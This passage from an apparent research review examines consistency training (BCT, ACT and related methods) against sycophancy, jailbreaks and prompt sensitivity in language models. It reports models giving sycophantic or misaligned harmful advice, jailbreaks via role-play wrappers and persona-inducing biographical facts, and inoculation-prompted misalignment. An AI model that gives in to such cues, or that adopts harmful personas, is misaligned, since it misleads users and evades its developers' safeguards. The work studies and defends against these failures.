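The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Pushing all solutions apart also helped, although it works against alignment, and combining it with alignment was worse than using neither. Variation between training runs could explain some of this. The main result has better support, because aligning correct solutions also raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 3.8 points for a 1.7B model, 6.2 for the 4B model and 5.4 for a 14B model.

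A model whose states all point in one direction would have zero alignment loss. Wang and colleagues argue that a term in the gradient of cosine similarity prevents the states from collapsing to a single point, but this term only keeps the loss from shrinking them. For unit vectors $\hat h_i$ and $\hat h_j$ with similarity $s$, the loss moves $h_i$ in the direction $\hat h_j - s\,\hat h_i$. If $\hat h_i$ is (1, 0) and $\hat h_j$ is (0.6, 0.8), this direction is (0, 0.8). Subtracting $s\,\hat h_i$ removes any pull along $\hat h_i$, so the loss rotates the vector without changing its length until the two vectors point the same way.

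The reward for correct answers and the small weight on the extra loss better explain the absence of collapse. The method worked well at the chosen weight of 0.001, but at 0.005 accuracy fell to 40.4%, lower than with no extra loss. At 0.01 accuracy was 35.9%, and training later diverged.

The same loss could align correct solutions to different wordings of a problem, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Checking the answers would also filter out some faulty paraphrases. If a rewrite changes "three apples" to "four apples", a correct solution to the new problem usually won't match the original answer, so the loss will not align its state with the others. This requires a checkable answer, and it would not catch a rewrite that changes the problem but not its answer.

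## Whether matching answers bring matching internal states

A model can give the same answer to two prompts while its internal states for them stay far apart, and it can give different answers from nearly identical states. This leaves two claims to test separately. Training for equal answers, as BCT does, may also make the internal states converge, and making the states converge, as ACT tries to do, may also make the answers match. If both claims were true, BCT and ACT would produce much the same model, and a developer could choose whichever takes less compute.

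### What equal answers imply about states

Suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates and the model has to choose between C and B. The output layer uses only the first coordinate, and C's score exceeds B's by ten times that coordinate's value.

| Prompt | State | C's lead | Probability of C | Distance from plain | Cosine similarity to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.1, 5) | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
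| Paraphrase | (0.1, −5) | 1 | 0.73 | 10 | −1.00 |
| With a user's guess | (−0.1, 5) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The model gives identical probabilities for the plain prompt and the paraphrase, even though their states point in almost opposite directions. The prompt with the guess has a state 50 times closer to the plain one, yet the model answers B. A loss on answers does not train the model to bring the paraphrase's state closer. A loss on squared distance is 100 for the paraphrase and 0.04 for the prompt with the guess, so nearly all of it comes from a difference that doesn't affect the answer.

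In a real model, equal probabilities for four answer letters fix only three numbers, while the state has thousands. Matching the whole next-token distribution is far more demanding. Let $g(y)$ be the output layer's vector for token $y$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the final states for two prompts. If the two distributions are identical, then for every token $y$ and a fixed comparison token $y_0$

$$(h_1-h_2)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=0$$

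A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens normally supplies enough vectors to cover every direction of the state space. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two states must be equal. (Most models rescale the final state before this step, so the unscaled states could still differ in length.)

This argument requires the output distributions to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between output distributions does not guarantee similar internal states. They compare two models rather than two prompts. They construct pairs of models whose output distributions can be made arbitrarily close, even though no linear map turns one model's states into the other's. They also found image classifiers that performed about equally well with quite dissimilar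 states.

A single model's internal states can also differ between two prompts when the KL divergence between its output distributions is small, because KL divergence gives unlikely tokens almost no weight. If a token has a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in a hundred million after the other, it adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But its log probability differs by 4.6, and the internal states have to differ enough to produce that difference.

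Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token, both at initialisation and after any finite amount of training. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions. Consistency training can therefore only bring states and answers close together, so the important questions are how close they get and in which directions.

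### What equal states imply about answers

Equal internal states guarantee equal answers if they include everything that later computation uses. For the first token of the response, the states need to match at every position of one layer, unless that layer is the final one, where a match at the last position is enough.

Later response tokens also attend to the prompt's states in lower layers. But matching the states at every layer and position would include the input to the first layer, so the two prompts would have to be the same text.

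Internal states that are close but not identical don't guarantee the same answer. By Liu and Chu's bound, a small distance between states limits the change in the answer only where the gradient is also small. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes earlier work that found stable regions in the residual stream, where small changes don't alter the prediction. Near the edge of such a region, a change of the same size can presumably alter the prediction.

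*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) gives an example of internal states moving closer together while predictions move further apart. It compares the states for an ambiguous word like "bank" in contexts that give it different meanings. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance between the two states was 0.07 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.17 in late layers, where the predictions differed most. The predictions should differ here because the meanings do, but the result shows that reducing the distance between states doesn't necessarily bring the outputs together.

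Similarity between states is still related to behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmful advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to confine the bad behaviour to that prompt. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of test questions with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

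Other system prompts fell in between, and those that brought back more of the behaviour tended to produce states closer to the average state in training. The rank correlation between the behaviour and this closeness was 0.89 for the 7B model and 0.77 for a 14B model. The similarity of the prompts' texts had lower correlations with the behaviour, 0.67 and 0.51. For a second trained habit, writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for closeness of states and weakly negative for text similarity.

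Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation for each behaviour, an advantage the text measure didn't have. They also note that their results are correlational. The chosen layers were 16 and 32 for harmful advice but 27 and 47, close to the output, for capitals, so a study of a single layer could easily miss the relevant similarity.

### Tracking each method's loss under the other

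Irpan and colleagues tested both claims by training one copy of Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT and another with ACT, and tracking both losses in each run. BCT lowered its cross-entropy loss, but the distance between the clean and wrapped prompts' activations rose. ACT kept the activations close together but barely changed the cross-entropy loss. Both methods made the model about equally resistant to wrong suggestions, so they conclude that the methods change the model in different ways.

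The rise in distance is the best direct evidence that training for equal answers need not make states converge. BCT's loss covers only the response, so nothing in it keeps the question's states near the clean ones. However, the states may have become longer, which can increase the distance between them even if their directions become more similar. For example, if training doubles the length of two states from 10 to 20 and narrows the angle between them from 30 to 20 degrees, their distance rises from 5.2 to 6.9, although their cosine similarity also rises, from 0.87 to 0.94.

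The flat cross-entropy under ACT is weaker evidence. Most of BCT's loss can be entropy, which training cannot remove, and a response with reasoning contains many tokens that the user's guess hardly affects. In the plant example, the KL divergence was 0.29. If that were the only removable loss in a response of 100 tokens, removing all of it would lower the average loss per token by 0.003. ACT could therefore bring the final answers much closer to the clean ones while barely changing the cross-entropy curve. The divergence between the two answer distributions would be a better measure.

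Gautam and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same model with four methods and two random seeds. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, which match the residual stream, MLP activations and attention weights respectively, lowered one another's losses. BCT mainly lowered its own loss. They regard this as a replication, but their BCT run hardly worked. The biased reasoning rate on MMLU was 52.0 points before training, 52.4 after BCT and 0.1 after ACT. Because the BCT run didn't make the answers match, it can't show what happens to the internal states when they do. Irpan and colleagues' run is more informative because BCT clearly reduced sycophancy in it.

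### Which directions the training changes

Gautam and colleagues also compared how the four methods had changed Gemma 3 4B's activations. They used 300 MMLU questions, with and without a wrong suggestion, and recorded activations at the last prompt token. For each method $m$ and component $c$, such as the attention output of a layer, they averaged the shift that training had caused on identical prompts:

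$$\Delta_c^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_c^{(m)}(x)-h_c^{(\text{base})}(x)\big]$$

If training moves the state for one prompt from (1, 2) to (2, 2) and the state for another from (3, 0) to (5, 1), the average shift is (1.5, 0.5).

The first control was a copy of the model fine-tuned on general instructions, which showed the effect of training without a consistency loss. The second was a set of random vectors scaled to the average length of the three state-matching methods' shifts. It showed the effect of a shift of that size in an arbitrary direction.

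At layer 13, the shifts from the three state-matching methods (ACT, MLPCT and AttCT) had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The similarity was close to zero for the random vectors and much lower for the instruction-tuned copy than for these methods. BCT's shift was nearly perpendicular to the three methods' shifts at layer 13, and its similarity to them was between −0.22 and −0.45 at the MLP output of layer 28. Adding one state-matching method's shift to the untrained model also reproduced much of the other two methods' effect in later layers.

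Gautam and colleagues infer that the three methods share a pathway through the residual stream, and that BCT writes a different correction into the same stream. They tested the role of the stream in three runs:

1. Run the untrained model and record the correct answer's lead over the suggested one.
2. Add a method's average shift at one component, and record how much the lead and the residual stream change.
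3. Add the shift again, but subtract the recorded change from the residual stream at a later layer.

If the shift raises the lead by 4 and the subtraction cuts that gain to 0.2, the stream at that layer accounts for 95% of the effect. The subtraction removed essentially the whole effect for all four methods.

This would probably happen with any vector, because a layer can influence later layers only by adding to the residual stream. Subtracting everything the added vector changed there undoes the vector's effect. The test therefore provides little evidence about consistency training. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from the attention and MLP outputs. In the residual stream itself, all the shifts, including the controls, tended to look alike.

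BCT moved the internal states in a different direction from the other methods, but this difference is also hard to interpret because the BCT run left sycophancy almost unchanged. A successful run might have moved the states in a direction closer to the other methods'.

In a final test, Gautam and colleagues selected prompts that the state-matching (ACT) model answered correctly but on which the untrained model gave the suggested wrong answer. They replaced the untrained model's residual state at layer 26 with the ACT model's state for the same prompt. The untrained model then answered 78% of these prompts correctly. Patches in early layers corrected few answers, as did patches from the BCT model.

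At layer 26 of 34, the patch may just copy an answer that the ACT model has already computed. The untrained model was also wrong on every selected prompt, so a patch could only improve its score. The result shows that ACT's correction is largely complete by layer 26, but not that it works by bringing the wrapped prompt's state closer to the clean one.

The average shifts also don't show whether the clean and wrapped states moved closer together, because they compare the same prompt before and after training. If training moves both states by (1.5, 0.5), the shift is large but the distance between them doesn't change.

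### A measurement across prompt formats

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct before-and-after test on ordinary prompt variants. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 11 classification datasets, each with 4 to 15 prompt formats. For each example, one loss trains the model to give the same answer under every format, using the answer that more than half of the formats produce. A second loss pulls the output probabilities of dissenting or unsure formats towards those of the confident majority. Hejabi and colleagues call this representation alignment, but both losses act only on outputs.

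They then computed the average cosine similarity between the final-layer states just before the answer for different formats of the same example. This similarity rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, by 0.040 on average. Agreement in the table is the chance that two randomly chosen formats of an example get the same answer.

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
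|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 52.3% | 78.9% | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| HellaSwag | 50.9% | 77.0% | 0.873 | 0.929 |
| WinoGrande | 68.9% | 77.3% | 0.805 | 0.975 |
| RTE | 85.1% | 93.4% | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| CB | 46.7% | 50.3% | 0.895 | 0.874 |

So training on outputs alone can bring internal states closer, but the gains in answer agreement and state similarity are barely correlated, with a rank correlation of only about 0.12 over all 11 datasets. ANLI R1 had the largest gain in agreement but one of the smaller gains in similarity, while WinoGrande had by far the largest gain in similarity and a middling gain in agreement.

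Hejabi and colleagues also checked whether states for different examples had merged. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance of examples from the centre of their label group fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between the centres rose from 0.028 to 0.032. On WinoGrande, a label only marks which of two options is correct, so examples with the same label have little in common. Their average distance from the centre rose from 0.037 to 0.077. General shrinkage can't explain why formats of the same question moved together, because different questions moved apart.

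This result may not conflict with the apparently opposite finding of Irpan and colleagues, because the measurements differ in almost every respect. Hejabi and colleagues used cosine similarity at one layer and one position, where the state directly determines the first token of the answer. If training on outputs brings states together anywhere, it should do so there. Irpan and colleagues measured unscaled distances over all layers and all shared prompt tokens, where there is much less reason to expect BCT to reduce them. Training could bring the final states together while leaving the states in the middle layers as far apart as before.

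All three before-and-after studies used models of three or four billion parameters. None tested freely written paraphrases, since two added a guess to the prompt and Hejabi and colleagues took their formats from a fixed collection of templates. All three studies also updated only attention weights or low-rank adapters, which may have made the state-matching methods' corrections more alike than they would be if all the weights could change.

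### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to report, layer by layer, how similar a model's states for paraphrases are both before and after consistency fine-tuning. There are measurements without such training. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds that similarity between paraphrases is low in early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the very last layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares related and unrelated pairs of prompts across layers and finds that their similarities follow different trends. An experiment could combine the two approaches:

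1. Train copies of one model with BCT, with ACT, and on clean prompts with the model's own responses. Use the same number of training tokens and several random seeds for each.
2. Test on new requests, each with several human-checked paraphrases and a version with a user's guess.
3. Pair each request with unrelated ones that have the same format, topic and correct letter. Without this precaution, two states might look similar in late layers only because both lead to C.
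4. At every layer, before and after training, measure the distances between variants and between unrelated requests, along with the KL divergence between the variants' answers.

The distance between the internal states for prompt variants, divided by the distance between those for unrelated requests, distinguishes convergence from a general shrinkage in all distances, as the table shows.

| What happens to the states | Between variants | Between unrelated requests | Ratio |
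|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| All states shrink to a tenth | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Only the variants converge | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated requests converge even more | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Researchers can compare the internal states of paraphrases of different lengths by using either the state at the last prompt token or the average state over all the prompt's tokens. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) used the average to align a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. Averaging ignores order, so a prompt with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average as one with those states reversed. Reporting both measures would be safer.

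The experiment should also test whether the distance between the states itself affects the answer. For each pair of variants, researchers could remove only the part of the difference between the states that lies along the gradient of the correct answer's lead, and in a separate run remove only the rest. Based on the two-coordinate example, the first change would remove most of the difference between the answers, even if it hardly reduced the distance between the states. If removing the rest equalised the answers just as well, distance would matter more than that example suggests.

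If the BCT copy answered consistently and its ratio fell from the middle layers onwards, training for equal answers would have made the model process the variants more similarly. If the ratio fell only in the last few layers, the model would still be processing them differently and correcting the answer late. A follow-up question whose answer depended on the states in earlier layers could then make its answers inconsistent again.

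## Whether trained invariance carries over to new kinds of change

Suppose a developer uses BCT to train a model on science questions that begin with "I think the answer is B". The developer can then check how much the model has learned with four tests, each less similar to the training prompts than the last.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | The same sentence before a history question |
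| The wording of the cue | "My money's on B" |
| The kind of cue | A worked example that marks a wrong option as correct |
| The failure | A role-play wrapper around a harmful request |

A model can pass the first two tests just by ignoring any sentence in which the user backs an option. This narrow rule doesn't help with a misleading worked example or a role-play wrapper, because neither contains such a sentence. Therefore, only success with new kinds of cue or new failures is evidence that the model has a general disposition to ignore irrelevant text. Developers need models with this disposition because they can't anticipate every cue a prompt might contain.

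### New examples of a familiar cue

Trained invariance can transfer very well to new wordings. Gautam and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on harmful advice with inoculation prompting, which ties the bad behaviour to one system prompt. Three models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 29 to 40% of the time under that prompt. The researchers then applied BCT with it as the wrapper, using about 200 pairs per model, and the rate fell to nearly zero. Although BCT used only the original wording, paraphrases and indirect allusions to the same behaviour also produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time after training. On medical and financial advice, the one notable exception was a prompt that openly asked for malice.

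BCT on one persona also worked on others. If a prompt opens with enough harmless biographical facts, a model may start to answer as the person they describe. With 32 such facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it took on none of the 44 identities in the test, and training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. However, the four test questions were also in the pool of 19 training questions, so the model may have partly learned fixed answers to them.

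### Eight cues left out of the training

For a harder test in the original 2024 BCT experiment, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only on prompts in which the user suggests an answer, then tested it on eight other cues. The table gives the biased reasoning rate in percentage points, except for "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, where it gives the share of answers that changed. The last column is the rate after BCT divided by the original rate.

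| Cue in the test | Original | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black square that marks correct answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Bet whose outcome misleads about whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
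| Wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The control, trained without any cues, had an average ratio of 0.88. It removed 5 of the 16 points that BCT removed, so pairing wrapped prompts with clean-prompt responses accounts for the remaining 11 or so. BCT did better than the control on every cue except the order of the texts.

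A cue's resemblance to the training cue explains little of the spread in ratios. Like the user's suggestion, the wrong label and the planted answer both state that a particular option is correct, but their ratios are 0.29 and 0.74. The black squares make no such statement, and their ratio is 0.41. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern either, though they offer explanations for the two failures. An argument may lead the model to copy its flawed steps, whereas the other cues probably just draw it towards an option. The order of two texts adds nothing to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore. A new order also requires equivariance, which BCT's training pairs can't teach because the clean and wrapped prompts list the options in the same order.

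Variety in the training cue mattered a lot. When Chua and colleagues used one version of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average ratio rose to 0.80, which erased about two thirds of BCT's advantage over the control. The number of BCT pairs seems to have mattered less, as the ratio was still 0.66 with 2,000 pairs instead of 10,000. The 2,000-pair run also used far more general instruction data, so the comparison isn't exact.

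BCT did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues took 600 questions, had GPT-4 reword each in ten ways, and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured the entropy of each model's ten answers to each question. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while seven As, two Bs and one C have an entropy of 1.16 bits. The average was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both the BCT model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

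The paraphrase result also hints at how BCT made the model more resistant to other cues. If BCT had made the model prefer its own answers by a wider margin, those answers should also have become more stable under rewording. They did not, which suggests that BCT mainly reduced the cues' effect on the model.

Some of the transfer was unwelcome. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT, and to 49.5% in the control, on tasks that generally require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text without correcting its errors. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had started to ignore instructions that looked misleading.

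### The same method on two newer models

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained both models with BCT on prompts that contain an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on that cue and five others. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and were much harder than the training questions.

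For each question, they sampled one answer with the cue and one without it. They counted a switch towards the cue if the model chose the suggested option only when the cue was present. Subtracting the switches in the opposite direction would give the difference between the two rates of choosing that option, which is essentially the biased reasoning rate. Opposite switches were relatively rare, so counting only the switches towards the cue should give nearly the same result.

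BCT reduced switching on the trained cue in both models. Across the five new cues, average switching fell for Llama but did not change significantly for GPT OSS. The main reason for the GPT OSS result was that the model followed the planted earlier answer significantly more often after BCT. This was the only cue in the test that spanned several turns of conversation.

One possible explanation is that BCT taught the model to keep its own view when someone else offers a wrong one. A planted answer looks like the model's own view, so the same training would lead the model to keep it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo became somewhat better at resisting planted answers after BCT.

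Transfer was possible for GPT OSS, because another method, which matches only how often the model follows the cue, lowered the average across held-out cues on both models after training on the same cue. When Imran and colleagues added misleading worked examples to the training, BCT's held-out reductions became comparable to the other method's. This may be another benefit of variety, although the held-out average then covered only four cues.

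The difficulty of the test questions probably made all of these cues harder to resist. Without any cue, the untrained models answered only 11 to 13% of the questions correctly. They presumably favored their answers only slightly over the alternatives, so even a weakened cue could change them. Imran and colleagues suspect that the jump in difficulty is why BCT achieved less here than in the original experiment, but they didn't test this.

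### From paraphrases to typos and random strings

CoIN, the contrastive method that pulls paraphrases together, transferred more broadly. Yan and colleagues trained it only on hand-written alternative instructions, with no typos or added noise. They then tested it on familiar tasks with four kinds of altered instruction. Programs made three of these by introducing typos, swapping words for similar ones, or appending random ten-character strings of letters and digits. The fourth kind was paraphrases in the style of speakers of six other languages.

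| Instructions | Accuracy: ordinary tuning | Accuracy: CoIN | Loss relative to clean: ordinary tuning | Loss relative to clean: CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Typos | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Replaced words | 63.1% | 67.5% | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Random strings | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Paraphrases | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

CoIN gained 1.5 points on paraphrases, the kind of change it had trained on, but 3.0 to 4.4 points on the three kinds it had never trained on. Ordinary tuning lost only 1.3 points on paraphrases, so there was little to recover. CoIN also gained 1.9 points on the clean test instructions, which were new to the model and so were effectively new paraphrases of the training instructions.

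A plot of the model's internal states for one grammar task fits this pattern. After CoIN, the states for instructions with typos, replaced words and random strings overlapped more with those for clean instructions, while the states for paraphrases stayed further away. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so its distances are only a rough guide. Still, a paraphrase probably moves the state further than a typo does, and a model that has learned to tolerate large shifts may handle smaller ones without extra training. This would also help explain why training on a user's suggestions did not help with paraphrases.

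*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting how much the weights change may also help. Its method splits a model's responses to the clean and altered prompts into segments, matches the segments by meaning, and penalises the matched segments that differ most. On summarisation, the method improved robustness to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and it carried over to other datasets better than earlier consistency methods did. The paper supports the method with a PAC-Bayesian argument, in which the possible gap between training and test error grows with the distance between the trained and initial weights. Standard bounds of this type cover new examples from the training distribution. Extending them to a new kind of perturbation requires an assumption about how it relates to the ones used in training.

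### Training against one failure and testing on another

Training against one form of sycophancy can have little effect on another. Gautam and colleagues' three state-matching methods nearly eliminated the effect of a user's guess, but they reduced sycophancy much less on opinion questions, where the user states a view and the model chooses whether to agree. The five models agreed with the user 90% of the time before training and 80 to 84% afterwards, when 50% would mean no sycophancy.

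They then trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on four. In the table, the sycophancy ratio is the ratio of biased reasoning after training to biased reasoning before, and frustration is the average score, from 0 to 10, on puzzles. The last column shows how much prefills raised the compliance rate.

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Effect of prefills |
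|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. A jailbreak and a wrong suggestion both pressure the model with confident, misleading text, so learning to resist one could help the model resist the other. Training against frustration teaches the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

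The idea is reasonable, but the table supports it much less well than it seems to:

- **Sycophancy after jailbreak training.** This training cut the sycophancy ratio to 0.42 without reducing jailbreaks, so it is hard to see how a learned resistance to jailbreaks could have transferred. BCT on sycophancy prompts left a ratio of about 0.66 on the same model, worse than BCT on jailbreak prompts. A general effect of fine-tuning may account for part of the drop, and the table has no control for it.
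- **Jailbreaks after frustration training.** The main table gives the rise from 0.49 to 0.87 as jailbreak success, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. If the appendix is right, the training made the model safer. The appendix defines the measure and discusses the result at length, so it may be the more reliable of the two, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.
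- **Frustration after sycophancy training.** MLPCT raised the score to 5.91 with sycophancy prompts and to 5.87 with frustration prompts. The rise therefore seems to come from the method, whichever failure it targets.
- **Prefills.** The baseline of 0.52 is Llama 3.1 8B's figure in the paper's separate prefill test. Gemma 3 27B's was 0.36, and against that baseline none of the three kinds of training made much difference.

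Other tests of the frustration-trained model give clearer evidence of harm. Its rate of biased reasoning rose by 14.4 points on prompts that included an argument for a wrong option. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to engage politely with other views when it should have pushed back.

BCT had opposite effects on the same model depending on where biographical facts about five dangerous figures appeared. It raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. General instruction tuning also lowered the score when the facts came after, to 67.8, so it could account for about a third of the fall under BCT. Gautam and colleagues suggest that facts after the question work like an instruction to play a role, and that a model trained to stay cooperative follows it.

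### Noise and blur in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition met the same problem earlier. The right answer is easy to define there, because a noisy photograph of a bear still shows a bear. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise had only chance-level accuracy, about 6%, on uniform noise.

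Later methods trained on random mixtures of many picture edits and did much better on a standard set of corruptions, even though developers kept those exact corruptions out of the training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether this was general robustness. They represented each edit $t$ by the average shift it causes in a network's features $\hat f$, and measured how close the nearest training edit $a$ comes to the average example of a test corruption $c$:

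$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big], \qquad d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

Suppose three training edits cause the shifts (5, 1), (−5, 1) and (0, −5), and the test corruption causes (5, 0). The nearest training shift is 1 away from the test shift, while the average training shift, (0, −1), is about 5.1 away. The nearest shift matters more because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of two corruptions, the error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

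One study of image corruptions compared 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Training with shifted copies of a picture laid over one another helped with motion blur, which looks similar, while colour changes didn't help. On new corruptions chosen to be far from the standard ones, the methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, though some still beat ordinary training.

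This may also explain why paraphrasing the user's suggestion helped BCT so much. More varied suggestions are more likely to include one that affects the model much as a new cue does.

### Shared responses and similar states

If Gautam and colleagues' explanation is right, the training should be useless or harmful where the right response differs from the one in training. The evidence mostly supports this. BCT on suggestions did no better than the control when the order of two texts changed, and it worsened performance on tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes.

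For training to transfer reliably to a new kind of change, it may well be necessary that the right response stays the same, but this isn't sufficient. The black squares and CoIN's results on typos support the idea that training helps when the response is the same, even if the new text looks quite different. But BCT on suggestions barely helped with arguments for a wrong option and didn't help with paraphrases at all, although neither changes the correct answer. The two kinds of image noise are an even clearer counterexample, because the correct label never changes.

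The explanation is also hard to test because "the same response" can be described in different ways. Planted answers and outside arguments call for the same response if the right response is to give the clean-prompt answer, but for opposite responses if it is to keep one's own view. Unless researchers fix the description before seeing the results, they could explain almost any outcome.

Surface similarity, at least when people judge it by eye, doesn't predict well whether invariance carries over either. Similarity inside the network predicted this better for images, and Kwon and colleagues' results with system prompts suggest that the same may be true for language models.

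Mintun and colleagues' distance would be easy to adapt to prompts, because researchers already use the average shift that a cue causes in a model's states as a steering vector. For each new cue, they could measure the distance to the nearest training cue and have people judge separately whether the two cues call for the same response. They could then compare how well the distance and the judgments predict the drop in biased reasoning after training. Eight cues would be too few for a convincing test, which would need several dozen, including some that shift the states in similar ways but call for opposite responses.

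## Lost distinctions, hidden ambiguity and reduced capability

Trained invariance can also spread to prompt changes that should alter the answer. After BCT, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse at copying a text without correcting its errors. A model is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer to two prompts that need different ones. This can happen without representational collapse if the internal states for the two prompts stay as far apart as before but the later layers don't use the difference.

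### Images that change meaning but not label

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an image classifier that cannot lose information, so running it backwards recovers the input exactly. The classifier outputs as many numbers as it takes in, but uses only 1,000 of them, as scores for the ImageNet classes. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. Its error rate on normal images was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks of the time. A related attack also worked on an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

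The ignored numbers still contained information about the class. In a simpler task, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one with 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from one sphere to the other without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the ignored numbers, did not have this weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards correct labels but does not encourage the use of every relevant feature once a few are enough. A check for collapse would miss this failure, because the states keep all their variety.

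Training a model for robustness can make it more likely to miss changes that matter, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small edits to handwritten digits until most human judges read a different digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. When the edits changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary network agreed with the judges' new label 51% of the time, while a network designed to resist small changes agreed only 8% of the time.

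A mathematical proof guaranteed that another network would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any edit within that limit. On 50 digits a researcher had edited by hand, its labels matched the judges' 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label stays correct after every permitted edit, and these edits had changed the digit. Consistency training similarly assumes that the correct answer is the same for both prompts in a pair.

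The excessive invariance also extended beyond the edits used in training. Networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on edits of 0.3 or more, even though training against one size of change gives little protection against larger ones. Normal test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test set contains few digits that are almost another digit. Tramèr and colleagues note that their results concern the final classification and imply nothing about the network's internal layers. The results therefore bear more directly on BCT than on ACT.

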